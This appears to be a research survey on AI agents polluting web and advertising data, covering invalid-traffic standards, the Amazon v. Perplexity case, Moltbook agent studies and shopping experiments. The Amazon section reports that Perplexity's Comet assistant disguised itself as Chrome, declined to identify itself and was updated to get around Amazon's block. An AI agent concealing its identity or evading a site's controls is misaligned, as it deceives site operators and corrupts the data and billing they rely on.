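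Websites are also blocking more agents. HUMAN's customers blocked 17.5% of agent traffic in July, nearly twice the rate in May. This gives makers a reason not to label their agents, since they can expect some sites to block agents they recognise.

### Which views an advertiser pays for

Advertisers have argued about non-human activity for longer than most, because a miscount makes their bill wrong. They pay for many online adverts by the impression, which is a single display of an advert. At $10 per thousand impressions, a million impressions cost $10,000. If 4% of them went to agents, the advertiser would pay $400 for displays that perhaps no person saw.

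The Media Rating Council (MRC) is the US body that sets standards for measuring audiences and accredits the companies that do it. It calls activity that must not count as human attention "invalid traffic." The MRC's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) divides invalid traffic into two categories by how hard it is to detect.

General invalid traffic is traffic that a company can identify with lists and routine checks. It includes visits from known crawlers, from data centres that consistently produce fake visits, and from software that cannot display images. Accredited companies must remove it from the numbers they bill on. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes more analysis to find, and includes traffic from hijacked computers, click farms and bots that pose as ordinary users. The MRC strongly encourages companies to look for sophisticated invalid traffic but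 does not require it for basic accreditation.

A delegated agent fits neither category well. When someone asks Comet to find a jacket, it passes the routine checks because it is a real browser that runs on the customer's own computer and displays the page. The MRC lists automated browsing from ordinary devices among the sophisticated kinds, but its examples are infected or hijacked machines and automation that someone has an incentive to run. The customer in this case still controls the computer. An agent that runs in a data centre is more likely to fail the routine checks, although the MRC makes an exception there for legitimate browsing from virtual machines. However, the MRC names non-human traffic as one of the main reasons for treating activity as invalid, and an agent's clicks are not human.

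The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (8 July 2026) lists "human-involved" exposure of AI agents to adverts among the grey areas that new standards need to address. The MRC plans to issue these standards in phases up to early 2027 and will audit companies under its existing rules in the meantime.

In its November 2025 complaint against Perplexity, Amazon argues that its advertisers pay for adverts shown to humans, so its engineers have to "detect and filter out these non-human impressions before billing advertisers" (quoted in *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, on the marketing news site PPC Land). Advertisers value an impression because a person might notice the advert and remember the brand, and an agent can't give an advert that kind of attention. When Perplexity's Comet browser opens a page of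 search results, the sponsored products load too and Amazon's systems can log an impression, even though the customer may read only the agent's summary.

One argument for counting agents is that they make real purchases. A delegated agent spends its user's money, so if it reads a sponsored listing and buys the product, the advertiser has got what it paid for. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, has gone further and described a future in which sellers compete for agents' attention and customers never see the adverts, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026).

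Which argument is stronger depends on how the advertiser is charged. An advertiser that pays per impression is paying for the chance that a person will notice the ad, so Amazon's argument is stronger there. An advertiser that pays a commission on each sale loses nothing if software placed the order. Payment per click is harder to judge. An agent might open six sponsored listings to compare them and buy from one, so the other five sellers pay for clicks without making a sale. People do this too, but an agent may do it more often because opening another page takes it very little effort.

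The MRC's 2020 rules treat activity as valid when people view adverts through an openly disclosed rewards programme, but companies are asked to report it separately. As a possible compromise, measurement companies could do the same with agent activity and let each advertiser decide what it is worth. They would first have to distinguish the agent's activity from its owner's. The MRC already asks for something similar with infected computers, where a company must remove the malware's activity and try to keep the owner's. An AI browser poses the same problem, because a customer might type a search, let the agent open ten results, and then take over to choose a size.

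A company that trains models on user behaviour needs the same separation, but it doesn't have to follow the advertising rules. It could leave an agent's page views off the advertising bill, count the agent's purchases as revenue, and keep both out of the data that trains its recommendations. To do this, it needs a label on each record showing whether a person or an agent produced it. Amazon asked Perplexity for such a label, and Perplexity refused.

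### Amazon v. Perplexity

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written for Amazon, dates the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity to November 2024, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that it managed. Amazon says Perplexity agreed to stop. In July 2025, Perplexity launched Comet, whose AI assistant shops through the customer's own Amazon account. Amazon detected the assistant in its store by early August and asked Perplexity to identify it.

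A browser normally identifies itself with a user-agent string, a line of text that it sends to a website with each request. Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, so its requests looked like those of a person using Chrome. Perplexity declined to add its own string. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that doing so would have allowed Amazon to block the assistant as well as recognise it. Amazon's engineers then had to identify Comet's traffic through forensic analysis of network and browser data. On 19 August they put up a technical barrier, and Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it.

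Copying Chrome's string does not by itself prove deceit. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an essay by a former Mozilla employee, explains that many websites switch off features for browsers they do not recognise, so new browsers routinely imitate established ones. Chrome's own string contains the names "Mozilla" and "Safari" for the same reason. But compatibility with old websites would not explain a new release that got around a barrier aimed at Comet. The essay also defends Comet's users, arguing that they install it deliberately and that those who use it to skip sponsored products have chosen that over the page Amazon designed.

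The missing label also affects Amazon's own data outside advertising. According to Kaba's letter, reviews, return rates and each customer's browsing and shopping history help customers find products in the store. An assistant that works inside a customer's account can add to that history. Unless Amazon filters out the assistant's activity, the jackets it opened and rejected may influence what the customer sees next time. The letter complains about security, poor service to customers and the cost of tracking the assistant, but it does not accuse Perplexity of spoiling this data.

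Amazon sent the letter on 31 October 2025 and sued four days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity replied with a blog post, "Bullying is Not Innovation", which accused Amazon of trying to remove users' rights to sell more adverts. Both companies had money at stake. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $19.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and adds that few consumers shop through agents yet.

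On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and relied on an earlier case in which Facebook withdrew a company's permission to use its site. The order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store and required Perplexity to destroy the customer data it collected there. The order never took effect, because Chesney gave Perplexity seven days to appeal and, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended it on 17 March.

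A panel of three judges heard the appeal in June and threw out the injunction on 4 August, in the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The anti-hacking law applies to whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without permission, so the judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's. The law firm Wilson Sonsini sets out the sequence they considered:

1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
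2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions, such as which button to click.
4. The assistant carries out the instructions in the customer's browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges also held that the assistant, "however advanced", is a tool and not a person, so under this law it is the customer who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. Amazon's claim under the California law failed for the same reason. The judges were also unconvinced by Amazon's evidence of harm. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, they found the argument that the assistant might not pick the best price or product weak and abstract.

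The judges kept their decision narrow, writing that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). An agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact a shop directly, could lead to a different result. The judges also did not rule on whether advertisers should pay for impressions that the assistant triggers. Their conclusion that the customer is the one using Amazon's site does not settle that question, because it concerns who accesses a computer, while an advertiser wants to know who saw the advert.

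For companies that want clean data, the decision removes one way to make agents identify themselves, at least in the western states and for agents built like Comet. The judges noted that Amazon can still set conditions in its terms of service, which already require agents to disclose that they are agents. But it is Amazon's customers who accept those terms. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the people who use Comet. Amazon would presumably be reluctant to sue its own shoppers.

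On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents", according to the petition quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, filed a brief in support. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the August ruling stands and Comet can continue to shop on Amazon. Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026), a trade-press account updated on 29 November, says the case is returning to the district court. It also mentions reports that Amazon has amended its complaint, so the next round may involve different claims.

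## A platform where every user is an agent

Amazon could not get Perplexity to label its assistant's activity, but such labels should be unnecessary on Moltbook, the social network discussed earlier, because only agents are meant to take part, though people may read the site. Moltbook launched in late January 2026 and works like Reddit. Agents post in topic-based forums called submolts, comment, vote posts up or down, and collect karma, a reputation score based on the votes they receive.

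Moltbook is the largest natural record of agents giving feedback. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyses 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from its first eight months. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%, so the studies of early 2026 describe an unusually busy period.

### How the agents post and vote

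The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an AI agent working on its owner's computer. The owner configures the agent with text files. One sets its personality, another its operating rules, and an optional memory file carries notes between sessions. None of these files requires the owner to state what the agent likes to read. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) points out that the agents also work elsewhere as personal assistants or coding tools, so the same software could also be a customer of an online shop.

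Moltbook writes part of the instructions that its own users follow. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent comes to use the site. Its owner installs a file of instructions from Moltbook, including one to add a recurring task to the agent's schedule. Every 30 minutes, the agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

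The researchers compared 41 archived copies of these instruction files with the activity on the site over 40 days. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the checklist and told agents not to post just because some time had passed. Daily posts fell by 48%, from about 33,900 to 17,600. The data end four days after the comparison date, and agents were already leaving the site, so the new wording may not explain the whole drop.

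The old checklist did not mention voting, though a separate reference file encouraged agents to upvote good posts. The new checklist told them to upvote everything they "genuinely enjoy". *Form Without Function* concludes that agents ignore this kind of advice until it becomes a step they have to carry out, but its evidence on voting is weak. After the change, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. The posts in the data drew about 3.2 million upvotes, and most of those posts predate the change, so something else had already led agents to vote.

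Agents hardly ever downvote. Downvotes made up 0.6% of the votes on posts in those 40 days, compared with a typical 10–20% on Reddit, and De Marzo and colleagues put the figure at 0.31% over the longer period. This alone could mislead the operators of a site that people and agents share. If people downvote 15% of the time and agents cast a fifth of the votes, the overall downvote rate is about 12%, and the operators might conclude that their content had improved.

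### How many people were behind the accounts

At the end of January, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that they could read Moltbook's entire database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Anyone could register accounts in bulk. Moltbook also had no way to check that an AI was in control, so a person could post as an "agent" with a simple command.

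*Form Without Function*, by contrast, found 106,916 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) linked to agents' profiles. All but eight controlled exactly one agent, and the paper concludes that there were no bot farms.

The two counts cover different accounts. Wiz counted every registration in the first days, while *Form Without Function* counted X accounts linked to the profiles it collected over 40 days. De Marzo and colleagues found that only about 185,000 agents, 12% of the 1.5 million, posted or commented in eight months. The agents that owners registered in bulk may have stayed idle. However, an X account is weak evidence of a separate person. About 71% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography, as one would expect if people had opened them only to register an agent. The number of people behind the active agents is therefore unknown and could be well below the number of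 agents.

The early data has two other problems. Until 1 February, outsiders could edit posts, and Wiz warns that votes and karma from that period may be unreliable too. Much of the content also came from simple scripts, which have no opinion about the forum. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that 57.2% of posts in the first month were commands for creating or trading a digital token, and that these commands made up 96% of all posts on 9 February.

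### A click model trained on agents' votes

Zerhoudi and colleagues tested how well a click model learns from this kind of record. Their data set, from *Behind the Prompt*, contains 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents in 4,257 forums, about half of everything posted in the site's first 12 days.

They scored each agent on five account signals:

- a verified email address (25% of the score)
- a confirmed link to an owner's outside account, such as one on X (25%)
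- karma (20%)
- the ratio of followers to accounts followed (15%)
- the ratio of comments to posts (15%)

The top 40% of agents by score formed a high tier and the bottom 40% a low tier. High-tier agents were active in 2.31 forums on average, compared with 1.15 for low-tier agents. They also received more upvotes, 2.71 against 1.73. The researchers treat the gap in upvotes as confirmation that the tiers are meaningful, but upvotes feed into karma, which is part of the score, so some of the gap results from how the tiers were defined.

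The researchers then trained a position-based click model, the kind described at the start, using upvotes in place of clicks. They gradually replaced high-tier agents in the training data with low-tier ones and measured the model's accuracy by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen case that ended in an upvote a higher score than a randomly chosen case that did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

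The AUC was 0.640 with only high-tier agents in the training data, and it fell steadily to 0.586 as the share of low-tier agents rose to half. The researchers describe this as a drop of 8.5%, but guessing would score 0.5, so the model's advantage over chance shrank by almost 40%, from 0.140 to 0.086. Even the best version was a weak predictor that put the wrong case first in 36 of every 100 pairs.

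The reason the accuracy fell is less clear. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that agents which upvote indiscriminately or follow a script corrupt the data. That explanation holds only if the tiers describe the agents that cast the votes, and *Behind the Prompt* does not specify whether they do. The data consist of public posts, comments and profiles, so a tier's votes are more likely the ones its agents' posts received. If so, the experiment shows that votes on low-tier agents' posts are harder to learn from, but it does not test whether those agents are worse judges.

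The public data also don't record which posts each agent saw, which makes it harder to separate examination from relevance with a position-based model. Both tiers consist of agents, so the 8.5% is not an estimate of what happens when agents replace people in a training set.

### Recommending forums to agents

Most recommendation methods assume that each user has lasting tastes that show in past behaviour. In *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, Li, Han and Zhang (2026) asked whether this holds for agents on the same platform.

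The study used ten weeks of data, from 27 January to 30 March, with 2.4 million posts and 992,000 comments. Removing agents with fewer than five posts or comments left 79,643 agents and 5,406 forums. There were no logs of what agents saw, so posting or commenting in a forum counted as a sign of interest in it. Nine methods were trained on the first nine weeks, and each then recommended ten forums that an agent had not yet used. The hit rate is the share of agents that posted or commented in at least one of those ten forums during the final week.

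For five of the methods, the researchers tried giving more weight to activity that had earned karma. The last column of the table shows the results.

| Method | What it recommends | Hit rate | Hit rate with karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | The likely next forum, given the order of earlier ones | 4.6% | – |
| ItemKNN | Forums that share members with those the agent already uses | 4.5% | 10.1% |
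| LightGCN | Forums near the agent in the network linking agents to forums | 4.5% | – |
| TopPopular | The busiest forums | 4.4% | 9.4% |
| BPR-MF | Forums that fit a learned profile of the agent | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| UserKNN | Forums used by similar agents | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| HybridMF | Forums that fit a learned profile and the agent's own posts | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| ContentBased | Forums whose posts resemble the agent's own | 1.1% | – |
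| Random | Any forum | 0.0% | – |

The top four methods were statistically tied, so recommending the busiest forums to everybody worked as well as any other method. The methods that model the individual agent did significantly worse. SASRec usually beats simpler methods on human data, but here using the order of an agent's visits did not improve its recommendations.

Li, Han and Zhang read this as a sign that agents' individual preferences are weak and that the structure of the platform matters more. Their division between structural and personal methods is not entirely clean, because LightGCN, which ties with the best methods, also learns a numerical profile of each agent. Low scores alone are also weak evidence, because the average agent used only about two forums and LightGCN gets similar scores on a public data set of Amazon book reviews, where the users are people.

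When the researchers looked separately at the 1,228 agents with at least 100 posts or comments, BPR-MF came last. It found 0.24% of the new forums that an agent went on to use, while ItemKNN found 0.84%. All methods do worse on such active agents, because they have already used the forums that are easiest to guess. But if personal methods only needed more data about each agent, BPR-MF should have gained on the other methods here.

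Agents' descriptions of themselves were almost useless. Matching descriptions to the content of forums gave a hit rate of 0.4%, and adding descriptions to ItemKNN brought no consistent gain. This is weaker evidence about preferences than it looks, because about 37% of the agents had no description and the median length of the rest was 33 characters, roughly the length of "helpful AI assistant for my human". A description like that would not predict much about a person either.

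Li, Han and Zhang also trained eight methods on four weeks of data and tested them one to four weeks later, and none became systematically less accurate over time. On human platforms, a recommendation model gets worse as its training data age, because people's interests change. Agents with fixed tastes would produce stable accuracy, but so would agents with no tastes, as long as the same forums stayed busy. Given how poorly the personal methods did, it seems more likely that the agents have no tastes. The test covers only a month, and the number of agents in it fell from 4,677 at the shortest gap to 1,895 at the longest.

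The study has no human comparison on the same site. It relies on published results from films, books and shops, where people choose among very different things. People who joined a new site with thousands of near-empty forums might also have gone mostly to the busy ones.

### Do agents have stable preferences of their own?

Other studies of Moltbook help separate an agent's style from its interests. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 of their own agents on the site for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Some agents differed only in their personality file, others only in their underlying model or only in their operating rules.

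The personality file had a large effect on style. An agent configured to explain things averaged 261 words per contribution, while one configured to speak rarely averaged nine. The model seemed to affect which forums agents used. With the default personality file, agents running on GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never left the general forum, one on Qwen 3.6 Plus used six forums, and one on Gemini 2.5 Flash used eight. Each configuration had only one agent, so chance could explain some of these differences. If they hold up, a site could mistake a difference between models for a difference between users' interests.

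Agents' posts had little to do with their stated interests. Feng and colleagues measured how closely each post resembled the description of the agent that wrote it, and set a threshold that only 5% of randomly matched posts and descriptions would pass. Among real pairs, 5.8% of posts and 11% of comments passed. The resemblance between posts and descriptions declined over an agent's first week.

*Form Without Function* likewise reports that 97.9% of agents never posted in a forum that matched their biography. Moltbook's instructions probably account for part of this. Every example post in the 41 archived files used the general forum, so an agent that copied an example would post there regardless of its biography. That forum received 63% of all posts.

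The evidence conflicts on whether agents respond to votes. Feng and colleagues report that agents, especially those with high karma, posted more after their most upvoted post than before it. However, they measured the share of an agent's posts that came after that post, which would also be high for any agent whose most popular post happened to come early. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examined what agents wrote and found that they kept to their own patterns and largely ignored feedback. Both findings could be true, since an agent could post more often without changing its subject. Even if agents do have stable writing habits, those are not the preferences among forums that a recommender needs.

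Copying may explain why popularity works so well. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) examines a small public wiki that thousands of agents discovered in June 2026 and used to help one another pass a timed test. Simple models in which each agent copies what it sees on the site reproduced how many agents gathered on each page and how they named themselves. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) compares language-model agents with people in a game where connected players guessed locations in search of a high-scoring spot. The language-model agents copied others more than people did, but how much they copied was only weakly correlated with how well they scored (0.25, against 0.87 to 0.90 for agents that followed statistical search rules).

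### Why votes hurt one model and helped another

The two main studies seem to disagree about votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that votes involving low-tier agents made a click model worse. Li, Han and Zhang found that weighting by votes from agents of every kind more than doubled the hit rates of TopPopular and ItemKNN.

The weighting formula explains much of the difference. In the unweighted data, an agent that has posted or commented in a forum gets a 1 for that forum, however often it did so. In the weighted data it gets

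weight = log(1 + karma the agent earned in that forum)

Suppose an agent writes one post in a philosophy forum that earns 9 karma, and 20 token commands in the general forum that earn none. Without weighting, the two forums count equally. The formula instead gives the philosophy forum a weight of log(10), about 2.3, and the general forum log(1), which is zero. It therefore drops every forum in which an agent's contributions earned nothing. More than half of all posts and 97% of comments on Moltbook receive no upvotes, so this removes a lot of activity, probably including many of the scripts. Li, Han and Zhang describe the effect as denoising, but they did not test how much of the gain comes from dropping unrewarded activity and how much from weighting the rest by votes.

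The click model also had a different task from the recommenders. It predicted individual votes, which are noisy, while the recommenders used vote totals from thousands of agents to predict where agents would post next. Totals can be informative even when single votes are not. BPR-MF, which has to learn a profile of each agent, gained nothing from the weighting. HybridMF also learns profiles and gained a lot, but it still did worse than recommending the forums with the most karma.

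Both studies measure success by what agents do, and neither measures whether a person would have liked the post or the forum. Upvotes could therefore predict very well where agents will go next without being much evidence of what people want.

De Marzo and colleagues report that upvotes on a Moltbook post correlate more strongly with its author's follower count (rank correlation 0.46) than with its number of comments (0.32). *Form Without Function* finds almost no link between upvotes and a post's length (0.06), although length is a poor measure of quality. Its data on harmful content are more informative. An automatic classifier labelled some posts and comments toxic, manipulative or malicious. The ten accounts with the most of these received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, a lower rate of downvotes than on the site as a whole.

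People also reward well-known authors and sometimes upvote abuse, so none of this proves that agents' votes are worse than people's. The one direct contrast is that upvotes rise more slowly with comments among agents. A post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues tested whether downvotes, authors' standing, the timing of votes or arguments in the comments could explain the gap, and none did. A site that used data from human users to predict how many upvotes a busy discussion would get would therefore overestimate the number from agents.

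### From Moltbook to a site with people on it

Zerhoudi and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to platforms that people and agents share. Li, Han and Zhang expect that a recommender trained on mixed data may learn less about people's individual tastes, because agents' activity dilutes the data about them. They also expect that tests of recommenders may favour the wrong method. Suppose a personalised method finds a suitable forum for 10% of people, and a list of popular forums does so for 9.5%. Suppose also that the rates for agents match those on Moltbook, which were 3.1% for BPR-MF, a personalised method, and 4.4% for TopPopular, a popularity list. If 40% of the accounts in the test belong to agents, the popular list scores 7.5% overall and the personalised method 7.2%, so the company drops the method that served its human users better.

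The size of this effect would depend on the kind of agent. Moltbook's agents mostly had no task to complete there and no one to satisfy. A delegated agent that shops every week for the same person follows that person's instructions, so its purchases may reflect that person's stable tastes. Memory could also matter. Li, Han and Zhang attribute the weak preferences partly to agents starting each session with little record of the last, and they expect that agents with richer memories might become easier to personalise for. They could not test this because the files that would show an agent's model and memory are on its owner's computer.

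## Controlled comparisons of what agents and people choose

Moltbook has no people who face the same choices as its agents, so we cannot use its data to measure how much agents' choices differ from people's. The difference matters because, in a record that mixes agents and people, the error equals the agents' share multiplied by that difference. The most direct way to measure the difference is to give agents and people the same options. Most shopping experiments have tested only agents, but one also recruited people.

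### The same products for agents and people

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in a mock online shop. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put the better product in the cart. In two-thirds of the trials, the researchers added a line of text under one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" or an expert's recommendation. Each model completed 1,500 trials, which covered 50 pairs of similar products and ten messages. Thirty people recruited online then made 50 choices each from the same set.

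The table gives the effect of each feature on the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points, for some of the models.

| Who chose | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Added message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | −10 | 34 | 32 | 31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8 | 43 | 32 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 62 | 25 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | 47 | 33 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | 49 | 34 | 31 |
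| GPT-4.1 Nano | 89 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

Ratings, prices and messages shifted most agents' choices in the same direction as people's, but by much more. The human figures are imprecise, since there were only 30 people and only the effect of messages was statistically significant among them. Even so, the gap on ratings is too large to be explained by the small sample, because 14 of the 17 models had an effect above 30 points. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and cheap model, mostly chose whichever product it saw first.

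Suppose a shop measures how much a better rating helps a product, and all the agents shopping there behave like GPT-5. If agents make 20% of the choices, the shop will measure an effect of about 16 points, although the effect on people is only about 5. If agents make 4% of the choices, the rough average implied by HUMAN Security's traffic figures, it will measure about 7 points.

These agents knew nothing about the customer, whereas a real customer usually says something about what they want. Cherep and colleagues tested six of the models with an added sentence about the customer, such as "The user is on a tight budget." The agents then chose almost entirely on the feature mentioned. Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, found something similar with the newer models Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Luna. When these models chose from pictures of shop shelves, prices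 had no clear effect. When the instructions described a shopper on a budget, a 1% price rise cut a product's sales by between 2.3% and 5.6%, depending on the model.

When an agent shops for someone, its purchases may exaggerate how much that person cares about whatever they mentioned. Someone who asks for a cheap jacket might gladly pay $5 more for a much better one, but an agent that treats "cheap" as the only criterion will not buy it, and the shop's records will suggest that the customer cares only about price.

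### Position on the page

Agents also choose products in some positions on a page more often than others, and the favoured positions vary between models. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels, so any link between these features and the agents' choices had to be causal. Each of three models made nearly 4,000 choices across eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines.

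All three models favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed. If all eight products were identical, an agent with no position preference would pick each one 12.5% of the time. The researchers' estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left product 37% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 13% and Claude Sonnet 4 11%. Claude would pick the second product in the top row most often, at 27%.

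The agents saw the whole page in a single screenshot, so the position effects did not come from a failure to scroll down. The effects persisted when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list of products and when they told the agents to ignore position.

This is a problem for the click models described at the start, which correct for position using the chance that a person looks at each place. Clicks from GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 would need different corrections, and a correction fitted to people would probably suit neither. Allouah and colleagues had no human group, but Kim and colleagues compare their shelf results with published studies of shoppers. Moving a product from the bottom shelf to the top multiplies a person's odds of picking it by about 1.1. For the three newer models, the figure was between 1.9 and 3.3, although the estimate for GPT-6 Luna is very uncertain.

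When the researchers turned the picture upside down, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash switched to the bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the image. The two models favoured a part of the picture, whichever shelf was there. Position mattered much less when the agent had a definite goal. If only one product on the shelf met a stated need, the three models found it 90% to 96% of the time, wherever it stood. Position effects should therefore be strongest when several products fit the instruction.

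### Labels and adverts

Shops often test whether a label such as "best seller" increases sales, and agents can make these tests misleading. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models pairs of matched headphones or coffee machines and added one sentence to one product's description. They raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point measures how strongly the sentence influenced the model's choices.

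At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the extra sentence almost every time, even when the sentence only stated a neutral fact. But the neutral sentence was worth only about 2% of the product's price, and "Only a few left in stock" was worth 1.6%, while a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen the product was worth 13%. An experiment on near-identical products could therefore find that a label has a very large effect on agents, even if a 3% discount on the other product would outweigh it.

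The effects also differed between models. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product marked as scarce 95% of the time, compared with 19% for Claude Sonnet. Buecheler and colleagues did not test people, and most of their models were old by the time the paper appeared in October 2026. The method is more useful than the exact percentages, which changed by several percentage points when the researchers reworded the task.

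In the eight-product shop, a "Sponsored" label made agents slightly less likely to pick a product. For a product that agents would otherwise pick 10% of the time, the label lowered the rate to between 8% and 9%. An "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised the rate for the same product to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model.

This doesn't mean that agents avoid adverts. For *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, Stöckl and Nitu (2025) built a hotel-booking site with a banner advert at the top and a sponsored hotel among the ordinary listings. Each agent attempted ten tasks ten times. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the banner's text as part of an image. The table shows the number of clicks in each set of 100 runs.

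| Agent's model | Banner, as text | Sponsored hotel | Banner, as image | Sponsored hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59 | 12 | 18 | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 0 | 27 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29 | 3 | 47 | 4 |

GPT-4o completed 84 bookings in the first version and 85 in the second, but most of its clicks moved from one advertiser to another. An analyst who assumed these clicks came from people would conclude that travellers had lost interest in the first hotel. Claude's clicks on the banner halved, but it often found the same hotel in the ordinary listings and repeated the banner's wording to justify its choice. The click count therefore understated the advert's influence.

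The high click rates are less surprising given that seven of the ten tasks asked for a romantic trip and the banner offered a romantic hotel. The experiment had no human group, so it shows how sensitive agents' clicks are to an advert's format, but not whether agents click more than people do.

AI can influence a log of people's choices even when people make the final decisions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. Many more people chose randomly selected e-books when a chatbot actively promoted them than when the books had ordinary placement in search results. A log of those choices would contain only human decisions, but they would partly reflect what the chatbot had been told to promote.

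### What changes when the model changes

Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release while Allouah and colleagues were working on their study, so they reran part of the experiment with the same products. The preview version had slightly favoured the bottom row, and the official release clearly favoured the top. The best-selling office lamp and toilet paper both changed, and one washing machine's share of choices fell by 26 percentage points.

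Behaviour was mostly stable when the model version did not change. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same results in late September 2025 as in early August, although Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row grew.

Newer models make fewer mistakes. In a test with otherwise identical products, GPT-4o failed to pick the one that was 1% cheaper in over 25% of trials, while GPT-4.1 missed a slightly cheaper product in about 9%. But making fewer mistakes does not make a model choose more like a person. In the experiment with the human group, the effect of a higher rating grew from 34 points in GPT-4o to 43 in GPT-4.1 and 62 in GPT-5, compared with 5 for people. The effect of an added message fell to 13 points in GPT-5, close to the human figure, but was 53 when the two products had the same price and rating. GPT-5 apparently relied on the message mainly when price and rating did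 not distinguish the products.

The preference for the top of the page has lasted longest. Allouah and colleagues found it in the models they tested in 2025, and Kim and colleagues found it in all three models they tested in 2026, using different tasks. No study has yet repeated the experiment that included a human group using the models of late 2026, so the current size of the gap between agents and people on ratings is unknown.

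### Judgements of text

Agents that vote on posts or rate a chatbot's answers judge writing rather than products. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared what AI models expect readers to like with what readers upvoted, using 1.17 million answers to about 26,000 questions on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. Vote counts depend heavily on how many people see a question, so the researchers ranked each answer only against others to the same question and grouped the answers into four levels of popularity. They then asked AI models to write an answer for each level and scored all the answers on logic, emotion and expression.

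The models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation to make an answer more popular. Among the real answers, the more popular ones tended to have more emotion and memorable phrasing, and explicit reasoning was linked to slightly lower popularity. A statistical model trained on the AI-written answers to predict popularity ranked other AI-written answers almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.95), but did no better than guessing on real answers (−0.07). AI judges that ranked the real answers directly did little better, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.18.

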